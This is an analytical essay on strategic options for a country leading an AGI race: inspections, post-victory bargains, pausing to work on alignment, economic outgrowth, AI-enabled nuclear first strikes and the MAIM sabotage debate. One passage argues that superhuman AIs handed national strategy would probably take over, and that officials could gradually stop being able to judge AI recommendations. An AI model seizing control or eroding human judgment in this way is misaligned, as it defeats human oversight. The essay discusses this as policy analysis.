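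To make inspections possible, Marsh suggests a register of where every powerful AI chip is and who owns it, and equipment that would let a data centre run approved models but not train new ones. He estimates that fitting and checking this equipment would take a few thousand vetted installers and auditors. He also warns that verification gets harder with time, as China makes more of its own chips and the number of chips to track grows. A leading state that waited until it was stronger would have more bargaining power but would be less able to tell whether China was cheating.

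The president could make the demand, but inspectors could enter China only if its leaders agreed. They might refuse, hide some of their chips, or insist on inspecting American data centres in return. Iraq accepted intrusive inspections only after it had lost a war. Adler acknowledges that getting China to yield might take a truly dominant lead, which the United States may never have, and that researchers have hardly studied how to verify that a country isn't building AGI.

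One-sided inspections would depend on a threat to attack if China refused, and would face all the problems of compellence. An American president might well announce a demand for such inspections but would probably not enforce it. Mutual inspections would be easier for China to accept, but the United States would also give up some of its own freedom of action.

### A bargain after victory

Aschenbrenner thinks that once it is clear the United States will win decisively, it should offer China a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous AI. He expects China to agree because it would know it could not win.

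Dario Amodei proposed a similar plan in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offer to share AI's benefits with more and more countries in exchange for their support. Its adversaries would eventually be isolated and better off taking the same bargain. Amodei's coalition could start recruiting before it had won, so his plan depends less than Aschenbrenner's on recognising the right moment to make an offer.

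Both cite nuclear precedents. Aschenbrenner has in mind the system that offers countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they forgo the bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 persuaded many countries to forgo nuclear weapons, but it let the Soviet Union and China keep theirs. The treaty is a precedent for how great powers deal with countries that have no bomb, which is easier than persuading the main rival to stop.

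China would also have to believe the promise. Libya gave up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in 2003 in return for better relations with the West, and in 2011 a NATO air campaign helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea's government said publicly that Libya had been tricked into disarming. The leading state could reassure China by delivering the benefits first, but only some of them would be safe to hand over. It could share a cure for a disease, for example, but an AI that designed and ran factories would help China catch up.

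China would also have its strongest reason to attack just when a US victory became clear enough for China to bargain. In a footnote to *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner says there will be a limited period before one country pulls irreversibly ahead, and a big incentive during it to disable the enemy's computing clusters. He hopes the deal will prevent this, but China would have to choose the deal over an attack that might work.

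Aschenbrenner rejects a treaty before an American victory as "fanciful", because either country could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. After an American victory, China would still be tempted to break the deal, and American enforcement would have to stop it. He says himself that American military power ultimately underwrote the nuclear system. His plan therefore still needs a president who would act if China broke the deal. Presidents are quite likely to offer such bargains, since offers are easy to make and let them claim credit for peace, but it is much more doubtful that they would enforce one against China.

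### Spending the lead, or handing it over

A leading country could also use its lead to make its own AI safer. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be able to "cash in" part of its lead, for example by delaying for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Such a delay would leave a country with a two-year lead 18 months ahead, one with a seven-month lead one month ahead, and one with a two-month lead four months behind.

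Marsh describes a fuller version, in which the United States would "burn the lead". The government would first build a lead of at least a year, sabotaging Chinese projects that would not cooperate. It would then develop the most capable AIs that people could still control and use the lead to have them work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. He prefers this to a race between private companies, but thinks an international agreement would be much safer.

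A company could pause briefly on its own authority. A longer national pause would need the president's support, and Trump's reply to Amodei's appeal in September suggests that he would be reluctant. China could keep working in the meantime. Pausing might protect the leader from its own technology, but it would not end the competition, because the rival would have nearly caught up by the time the pause ended.

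Handing strategy to the AIs, for example through a vague instruction to "preserve American leadership", is the most drastic choice. Marsh thinks superhuman AIs might build a decisive advantage much more easily if nobody insisted on keeping control of them, but that they would probably then take over. Nobody can yet verify that they deserve that much trust.

A president might never explicitly decide to hand strategy over to the AIs. Officials could instead accept more of the AIs' recommendations each month, until they could no longer judge them. That makes this option more likely than its danger would suggest. American promises would mean less to China, because the people making them would no longer choose the strategy. China might then hand over more of its own decisions to AIs to keep up.

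### Winning by growth alone

The strongest reply to Gwern is that the winner might not need any of these plans. He thinks a leader that simply enjoyed the economic growth would slowly lose, but if the growth were fast enough, its economy could become so much larger than everyone else's that a Chinese AGI no longer mattered. The president would only have to pursue growth, which every president wants, and would not have to order an attack.

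Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a speculative analysis from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, works out when this could happen. At the roughly steady rates of recent decades, two economies that grow equally fast keep the same relative size. AGI and robots could change this, because a country could turn its output into more workers, which would produce more output and then still more workers. The growth rate would rise as the economy got bigger. Forethought illustrates the idea with the formula

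*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *t* is time and *k* measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. At any moment the growth rate is *k* times current output, so the bigger economy grows faster. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and everyone else together has 40, and set *k* at 0.001 a year, so that they begin by growing at 6% and 4%.

| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
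|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

These numbers are invented, and the formula makes the leader's output infinite two months after the last row, so at best it describes a temporary phase. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much. But the example shows how a moderate lead could become enormous without any hostile act, with little of the change visible in the first ten years.

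The leader has to start with more than half of world output, because the other countries can trade with one another and grow as a single bloc. The United States has about a quarter, and together with its allies it already has more than half. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could raise the US share to around 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise during the Industrial Revolution.

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States suddenly stopped trading, it would have to learn to build the Dutch-made machines that print advanced chips. Forethought suggests that the United States could separate its economy gradually, or threaten to do so to get better trade terms. Permanent dominance might seem worth a temporary loss of output.

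Forethought is more convinced by another objection, that other countries would copy the leader's inventions. AGI would provide a lot of mental labour, but most of the world's factories, machines and manual workers are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI services to, say, German manufacturers, who would use them to build better robots in Germany, and those robots would build more robots there. The US government could ban such sales, but this would cost American companies revenue and might send their customers to Chinese suppliers.

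A government that simply lets its companies make as much money as possible will spread the technology around the world, which tends to help its rivals keep up. To outgrow them, it would have to block profitable sales for years, guard its inventions, and perhaps make Americans poorer for a time. Forethought concludes that a leading country could probably do this, but only with a concerted effort, and is unsure whether any would try. It thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their existing controls on chip exports to China.

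This is still the best answer to Gwern's fourth premise. American presidents of both parties have restricted chip sales to China, which shows they will give at least some of the orders required. Those orders were easier to give than an order to bomb a data centre would be. It would be harder to keep the restrictions in force through a decade of lobbying by the companies that lost sales, particularly if allies wanted to trade with China.

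### What the rival could do in the meantime

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. A commenter discussing it on LessWrong argued that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a long enough head start in an intelligence explosion, provided the others did not attack it or impose a very strong embargo or blockade.

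China would have years to respond. It could copy or steal the technology, or form a trading bloc with countries the Americans had shut out. It could withhold materials the Americans needed. When it restricted exports of rare-earth metals in 2025, some foreign car factories stopped work because they could not get magnets. It could also build more nuclear weapons while it could still afford to, or sabotage American data centres.

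Outgrowing China would not disarm it. North Korea has kept its bombs with an economy roughly a thousandth the size of America's. A China with 1% of world output could still threaten the leading state with its missiles unless that state used its wealth to build a reliable defence against them. The leading state might eventually grow rich enough to build one, and Chinese leaders would know that long before it was ready.

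In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the economist Sytsma (2026) simulated 4,000 versions of such a contest between a leader and a follower. He varied how fast technology spreads, how much countries learn from using AI, and how strongly AI improves itself. The leader's initial advantage lasted between three months and two years. After 20 years, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income in about half of the runs. In about a fifth, the two were converging. In the rest, the gap was growing, but the leader was on average only 30% richer.

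These shares are not probabilities, because nobody has measured most of the quantities in the model and Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges. A technological lead is self-reinforcing in more than 60% of the range he allowed for AI's effect on its own progress. That choice of range strongly affects the results, because leads were self-reinforcing in 96% of the runs with a hundredfold gap. If copying usually outpaces self-improvement, hundredfold gaps should be much rarer.

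Sytsma's model let the follower restrict the leader's access to chips and supply chains once the leader's income was five times the follower's. Medium-strength restrictions prevented the hundredfold gap in only 6% of cases when AI was improving itself, but in 68% when the leader was growing by reinvesting its income. Acting earlier helped in both situations. But China would find it hard to restrict American chips, and the model leaves out war and new alliances. Sytsma also stresses that such an economic advantage does not imply that the leader could coerce anyone.

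A government that was falling behind and had studied this model would try to act early, without waiting for proof, while the gap was still small and the Americans might not yet think of themselves as winners. That would be well before the point at which Aschenbrenner expects the loser to negotiate, which is when it sees that it cannot win.

### What players recommended in RAND's exercises

No president has yet had to choose between these options, but RAND has simulated a similar choice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise called Two Moonshots, in which players had to recommend a course of action to the president and a facilitator played the national security adviser. The players first read intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learned that a leading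 American company had passed a performance threshold that it claimed was AGI and wanted direct government support.

Players often recommended investing capital and relaxing energy regulations, and they looked for ways to give AI companies access to sensitive or classified data. Like the Commission's 2024 proposals, these measures would speed up the country's AI development. On China, players who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American work or counter China's progress, while those who worried more about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China.

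The players also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give the first country to have it a durable advantage, and what it could use AGI for in the long run. These questions are close to Gwern's, and the players were asking them after the company had claimed success.

The series has included people with relevant experience. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential* that 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists took part in ten runs of a different scenario, about an AI-designed virus. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe in *Infinite Potential* another scenario, in which players acted as the cabinet-level committee that advises the president and had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AIs. But advisers in an exercise do not face the consequences of their advice, and none of them is the president. Girven,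 who works on the series at RAND, says its goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

Two Moonshots also stops too early to test Gwern's prediction directly, because its players were responding to a company's claim to have built AGI and never played through a year of using it against a rival that had none. It does suggest that willingness to act depends on what people believe about the technology. Players who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by cutting short its usual procedures. Officials would normally use those procedures to raise the objections that Gwern expects to stop a president from acting.

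## Whether advanced AI would cancel nuclear retaliation

A president is unlikely to order an attack on Chinese AI laboratories while China can respond by destroying American cities. If AI removed that ability, much of the reluctance Gwern predicts might disappear. Governments have mostly attacked rivals' weapons programmes when the target could do little to retaliate, and a China without usable missiles would be more like Iraq in 1981, when Israel bombed its nuclear reactor.

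Aschenbrenner is confident that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines, and in *Situational Awareness* he imagines millions or billions of mouse-sized drones sneaking behind enemy lines to sabotage nuclear forces. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) gives the most detailed argument that such an attack could work, and it assumes only that AI makes military engineering about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, not that superintelligence exists. James Fearon takes the opposite view in "One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution", his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025).

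In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Lawfare, 2025), Goldstein and Salib are unsure whether nuclear deterrence would survive AGI, but argue that the race looks bad either way. If deterrence survives, the winner will not rule the world. If AGI threatens deterrence, everyone is in danger whoever wins, because countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate, and if they fail, fear of retaliation will no longer keep the peace. The second half of this argument seems weaker than the first, because someone who favours racing could reply that if one country is going to be able to disarm all the others, it is better to be that country.

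Strategists call an attack that destroys a rival's entire arsenal a "splendid first strike". The attacker could also try to block the order to retaliate, or shoot down any surviving missiles.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Submarines are the hardest nuclear weapons to find. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who work on AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, explained why in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly have to listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean distorts it on the way. Modern submarines also make very little noise compared with their surroundings. Nuclear submarines have collided because they could not detect each other.

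AI could help find submarines by combining faint evidence from many sensors, including sonar, magnetic sensors that detect a steel hull, and radar satellites that look for a slight wake on the surface. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that sensors placed in advance between Greenland, Iceland and Britain could warn a navy when a submarine passes through. Pimpale would also use satellites with lasers, which he says could detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. He acknowledges that satellites would reveal submarines only temporarily, and that following them would take underwater drones much more capable than today's.

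A country could protect its submarines by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, jamming enemy sensors, or keeping the submarines in guarded waters near home. Fearon relays a suggestion that China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai and America could put them in Lake Superior, where no hostile navy could reach them. Winter-Levy cites a paper by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

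From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States often tracked Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Pimpale writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the Americans could track almost all the Soviet missile submarines in the 1980s, and that a secret government study in 1983 found that, on generous assumptions, the new MX missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. No president attempted a splendid first strike, and Winter-Levy thinks the United States never came close to being able to carry one out.

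China and Russia also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels and move at night or under cloud. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI could search them much faster. Speed matters because an attacker would have to bombard the whole area that a truck could have reached since it was last seen.

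Suppose a truck travels at 40 kilometres an hour, and 30 minutes pass between the last sighting and the arrival of the attacker's missiles. The truck could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,260 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys any truck within three kilometres, the attacker needs about 45 warheads for that truck, ignoring overlaps. If AI and faster missiles cut the delay to ten minutes, the attacker needs only five. But if the truck drives twice as fast, the number goes back up to 20. The defender can therefore undo much of the improvement without advanced AI, whether by driving faster, hanging nets over roads or building decoy trucks.

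These countermeasures work only if the trucks are on the road. Pimpale points out that in peacetime Russia and China keep them in garrisons, bombers sit at known airfields, and only a few submarines are at sea. He therefore thinks an attack without warning would be the most technically feasible.

### Stopping the order to retaliate

To retaliate, a country with surviving missiles must also detect the attack, decide how to respond and send the order. The United States uses more than 150 systems for this, including satellites, radars and command posts. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. He doubts that an attacker could simply hack the warning systems. But Anthropic's AI model Mythos has found software vulnerabilities, and he thinks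 an attacker could use such flaws to confuse or delay the defender.

Winter-Levy also considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken command and control, and the hardest to assess. The attacker would probably need continuous access to some of the best-protected networks, access that the defender might discover at any time. Testing the malware on the real network could look like the start of a nuclear war, so the attacker would have to test it on a model built from incomplete knowledge. Fearon adds that the damage to communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. He suggests that defenders could disconnect more systems from outside networks and send orders using random codes printed on paper.

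Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground and would probably survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Retaliation also might not need an order at the time. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an attack killed its leaders, although Horowitz notes that accounts differ on how it worked and whether it was fully deployed.

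Goldstein and Salib think more countries might build "dead hand" systems, which would launch automatically unless someone regularly cancelled the launch. A desperate government could also threaten to explode a hidden stockpile on its own territory, so that smoke and a collapsing climate would harm everyone. No missile defence could stop such an explosion. These methods would make retaliation more certain but also make accidental nuclear war more likely.

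### The price of a missile shield

Land-based missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, travelling through space at 20 times the speed of sound. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale puts their accuracy at 55%. Firing four at one warhead would give a 96% chance of stopping it if their failures were independent, but 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads. The attacker can also add cheap decoys.

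AI could help interceptors tell warheads from decoys, predict their paths and react sooner. But the AI would need data about foreign decoys to learn the difference. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (Winter-Levy and Lalwani, 2025) points out that America's rivals have strong reason to hide that data and could run misleading missile tests.

Pimpale's main argument is that AI could make interceptors cheaper than the missiles they stop. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor $10 million. The country with the missiles can then overwhelm a defence for a tenth of what the defence costs. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still paid $1 million for a missile, the defender would have the advantage. He envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit, since most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. They would cost $1 trillion at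 $10 million each, but $10 billion at $100,000 each.

Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies as evidence for the tenfold saving, but those accounts support a smaller one. Research, development and administration made up roughly half to 70% of the companies' spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from making and launching the rockets. Some of it might, because the price of parts includes engineering work. A star tracker, which measures a satellite's orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

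Even a perfect shield against missiles would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo meant to travel thousands of miles. Fearon also thinks a country could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities in advance, perhaps along drug-smuggling routes. He concedes AGI might detect such smuggling, but doubts a government could ever be confident it had found every bomb.

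### Three hundred warheads

Rodriguez, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, summarises Winter-Levy and Lalwani as arguing that even a 95% effective first strike would not change the stakes. An invented example shows why. A rival has 300 deliverable warheads, and an attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, 15 survive, and the chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 300, or about one in five million.

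The table also shows what would happen if a missile defence then stopped 90% of the surviving warheads.

| Probability of destroying each warhead | Average number surviving | Chance that none survives | Average number getting past the defence | Chance that none gets past it |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.95 | 15 | 0.00002% | 1.5 | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3 | 5% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 0.999 | 0.3 | 74% | 0.03 | 97% |

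At 0.99, without a defence, the attacker could expect to lose about three cities and would have a one-in-20 chance of losing none. Most presidents would surely refuse those odds if the alternative was a rival with AGI and no war. The last column shows why Pimpale thinks missile defence makes a disarming strike viable. A strike could be fairly dangerous when combined with missile defence, even if each would be inadequate alone.

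These calculations assume that failures are independent, but in a real attack many would have the same cause. If one AI system identifies all the trucks, a decoy that fools it once may fool it everywhere. In the extreme case, the attack would have a 95% chance of destroying all 300 warheads and a 5% chance of destroying none. The average number of survivors would still be 15, whereas independent failures would almost certainly leave between about five and 25 warheads.

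Shared failures can therefore make complete success more likely while making failure far worse, and the average number of surviving warheads doesn't reveal this. Better equipment doesn't necessarily reduce the risk of such a failure. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the rival has deceived the targeting system so badly that half of its 300 warheads survive. Improving the probability of destroying each warhead from 0.99 to 0.999 in all other cases would reduce the average number of survivors from about 5.9 to 3.3, but the president would still have a 2% chance of facing 150 warheads.

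Nobody could measure that 2% in advance. To be 95% confident that a component fails less than once in 1,000 uses, engineers need about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure. They can do that with a valve or perhaps a guidance system, but they cannot test a disarming strike against China even once. Fearon does not see how even AGI could reliably estimate the chance of success when thousands of uncertain steps all have to work.

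### What a president would have to believe

Lalwani imagines telling the president that an AI system knows with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. The president might doubt the system. Even if he believed it, he might not be sure enough to attack, and attacking would mean launching hundreds or even thousands of nuclear weapons. Winter-Levy adds that leaders know what a nuclear war would look like but are much less certain how bad it would be if another country won the AI race. It is hard to choose a war that looks certain to be horrific in order to avoid an outcome that might be less bad, which supports Gwern's prediction.

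Strategists disagree about how perfect a first strike has to be. Many academics think that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal hit American cities, any talk of victory would be meaningless. The US government has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing 20. By that reasoning, a president who was sure that China was about to launch 300 warheads would have good reason to strike first even if three survived. But an exit plan has to be one the president would order when no such attack was coming, and then the three surviving warheads would be a disaster he had caused.

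An attacker also faces a trade-off between surprise and political will. Its best chance would come in peacetime, when the trucks are in their garrisons, but the president would then have to start a nuclear war without a crisis to prompt it. In a crisis he might be more willing, but China would by then have sent out its trucks and submarines. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears the other will strike first.

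More accurate missiles could weaken the moral objection because they could destroy silos with much smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands. A president might find such a strike easier to order, though still much harder than bombing a single reactor.

Pimpale also suggests that the leader could display its new capabilities, hoping the rival would give in without a fight. The leader would then not have to order an attack, but the rival would learn what it had to counter and have time to do so. A secret capability would be harder to counter, but the leader could not use it as a threat without revealing it.

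### Short windows

Winter-Levy compares how quickly AI progress turns into a military advantage with how quickly threatened countries respond. The risk would be greatest if the advantage came faster than the response, because there might then be a short period in which one country could disarm another. China would be able to see the leader building satellites and interceptors, but it might not notice software that suddenly made better use of existing intelligence, and so might not know that it had become vulnerable.

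The main reply is that armed forces would be slow to use the new capability even if the AI improved overnight. Pimpale himself estimates that a country would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a sufficient lead in AI. The gap between American and Chinese models currently averages seven months. If the rival reached the leader's level of AI after that long, it would have 17 to 53 months to use comparable AI against the leader's preparations. A window for a disarming strike would therefore require a much longer lead, a growing lead, or a rival that was slow to react.

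Aschenbrenner might answer that a superintelligence would find a much faster method. Fearon objects that if we assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, we can imagine endless threats and plan for none of them. He instead proposes some limits. For example, if a general privately tosses a coin to choose between routes, no intelligence can predict the choice without information about the toss. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AGI that could control people's minds, but thinks we might then have bigger problems than nuclear weapons.

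Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further and argues that the calculations needed to find all of a rival's weapons may be impossible for any computer, particularly when the rival is trying to deceive it. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his idea that AI could become a "fog of war machine", making deception more effective instead of the battlefield more transparent. Winter-Levy is sure that the calculations are very hard, but not that they are impossible.

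A country could also act on a mistaken belief that its rival could no longer retaliate. Horowitz notes that people often overestimate a new technology early on and stop checking it for errors. If an AI system seemed to have found every Chinese submarine, its users might trust it most when they understood it least. China could also wrongly believe that it had lost its ability to retaliate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan warns that AI able to find submarines reliably could erode confidence in retaliation. Horowitz expects countries with less confidence in their second-strike forces to take more dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear systems, and they might also consider attacking first.

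### What nuclear retaliation does not protect

Even if nuclear deterrence survives, the winner of an AI race could still gain a lot. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States would not risk nuclear war over it. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with AGI to win more of these conflicts between great powers' allies and clients. They think that if China won the race, the United States could defend its own territory but might be unable to stop Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

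Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. China would probably accept a very high risk of nuclear war in response to an open attack on its mainland, but it might accept much less over an AI training run that failed for no obvious reason.

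## Threats to sabotage a rival's AI project

Gwern asks what the winner of an AI race would do with its lead, but the country that is behind may have to decide first. If Chinese leaders believed an American laboratory was a few months from superintelligence, they could wait and hope for good terms or try to sabotage the project. The threat of sabotage alone might persuade the Americans to stop.

In March 2025 three Americans argued in the paper *Superintelligence Strategy* that great powers would make such threats and should learn to live with them. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction (MAD). The three were Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

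### What the paper proposed

The argument is that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate every other country, or could lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would lose either way, so they would have reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every great power expects sabotage, none will dare to bid openly for dominance.

The possible attacks form what strategists call an escalation ladder, from mild to severe. A state could begin by secretly sabotaging training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres, and then bomb them. The most severe step would be to attack targets unrelated to AI.

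The paper also set out conditions for keeping the standoff stable. Governments should tell each other which projects they would find intolerable and how they would respond. They should build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid protecting them so heavily that a rival panics. They should keep watching each other's projects and eventually accept inspections.

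The paper argued that MAIM already described the great powers' situation and was worth preserving. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt more cautiously expected it to "become the default regime" as nations recognized the possibility. This prediction is easier to defend, since governments were not openly making such threats in 2025.

### An attack instead of a reprisal

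Under MAD, a government has to respond to one event, a nuclear attack, which it could hardly mistake for anything else once warheads had landed. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear retaliation dependable. The red line is clear, the victim can see the attack coming and knows who launched it, and enough of its own weapons will survive and reach their targets. The weapons also do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. Wildeford and Delaney judge that MAIM lacks the clear red line, visibility, attribution and shared understanding, and are unsure whether it meets the other three conditions.

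Hendrycks and Khoja answered this comparison in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025), arguing that MAIM was never meant to work by retaliation. A state would disable a rival's project because it saw the project as an imminent threat, much as the United States has tried to disable Iran's nuclear programme. It would therefore not need weapons that could survive a first strike, and sabotage could discourage a racing state even if nobody found out who was responsible.

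This is a good answer to the complaint that MAIM is a poor copy of MAD, but it makes the order to sabotage harder to give. A president who retaliates after a nuclear attack has already lost cities, while a leader who orders sabotage puts an intact country at risk and can nearly always wait another week for better intelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja would say that the leader has more to fear from waiting. They expect powerful states to see a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as a threat to their existence, and sabotage as self-defence. If the leader believed this, his threat would be what Schelling called a warning, a statement of what he would want to do anyway. Whether MAIM is executable therefore depends first on what the leader can find out about the rival's project.

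### Seeing the project

AI data centres are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI requires billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. They also describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax, which helps foreign spies.

It is much harder to tell what is happening inside the buildings. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits, Jason Ross Arnold argued that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable guides to progress, because a better algorithm or a more efficient way of learning from data could matter as much. His main example is DeepSeek's R1. It needed much less infrastructure than the leading American models, and senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said it surprised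 them.

Arnold also counted at least a dozen American laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. Chinese intelligence would have to watch all of them. American intelligence would have fewer ways to gain access, since the leading Chinese companies have close ties to their government and China places few limits on counterespionage. Either government might also spread false information to make its own projects look less advanced.

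The spies could make two kinds of mistake. They could miss a real breakthrough, or they could mistake something harmless for one, such as a stockpile of chips that China had bought for a national cloud-computing service. An invented example shows how common the second mistake could be. Suppose there is a 5% chance in a given year that a rival is about to reach superintelligence, and that an intelligence agency would raise the alarm in 90% of such years and in 10% of other years. The chance that a given alarm is real is then 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), or about 32%, so a leader who attacked at every alarm would be wrong about two times out of three.

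Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anybody adopts MAIM. They see this as a reason for more inspections and talks. This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but it doesn't help a leader who has to decide quickly whether an alarm is real.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggested that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) objected that this is circular. A state would need inspections to know when a rival had crossed the line, but it could get them only by making a believable threat to attack when the rival crossed it. To avoid this problem, the state might have to threaten something other than a dangerous AI project, which would look a lot like blackmail.

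Even with perfect espionage, a government would not know what the technology was going to do. Delaney, reviewing the debate for IAPS in December 2025, noted that influential people in China seem more inclined than Americans to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If those doubts are mistaken, China could have accurate information about an American project and still see no reason to attack it.

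### Choosing the moment

Hendrycks's preferred red line is what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. This is the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. He expects the recursion to take months and to be both visible and vulnerable to sabotage.

Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could react. Some people expect a recursion to go too fast for a rival to notice and respond. AIs that write ordinary software also differ very little from AIs that do AI research, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at both. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often improve it further after training. A foreign government would have to judge all of this from outside the project.

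A laboratory might also cross the line gradually. If AIs did half of a laboratory's research this year, 70% next year and 85% the year after, a rival would have no obvious day to attack. Salami-slicing weakened the threat of massive retaliation in the same way.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, a recursion would take months to years to produce superintelligence, which would leave a rival time to act. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the country's critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws that require "reasonable" conduct are also vague, yet people mostly obey them. As a last resort, a state could carry out a small act of sabotage to show that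 its rival had gone too far.

The point about vagueness is persuasive for the racing state, since an American president can worry about provoking China without knowing exactly what would provoke it. But an ambiguous line does not help the Chinese leader decide when to attack, and his advisers can always argue that the project has not quite reached the dangerous stage. A small warning attack would also force China to choose between revealing its role, which gives up the protection of secrecy, and hiding it, in which case the Americans may blame a faulty cable or another country and miss the warning.

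Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering enough of them in one place to train a frontier model. Other governments could detect a chip factory or a huge data centre far more easily than a change in a laboratory's research methods. But a leader is less likely to risk war by attacking a building that might contribute to superintelligence in five years than to stop a system that might arrive next month.

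The speed of AI progress creates a similar problem. If progress is slow, China can keep up by copying or stealing, so it has little need to attack. If progress is very fast, China may have good reason to attack but no time to decide. Delaney thinks an intelligence explosion lasting months to years would give China time to notice and respond, so his case for MAIM depends on progress at that intermediate speed.

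### Doing enough damage

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), was one of the first detailed critiques and appeared only days after the paper. Mazarr summarised it in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* in early 2026. The three strategists did not think the basic threat was credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They added that a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked could then prevent the attack.

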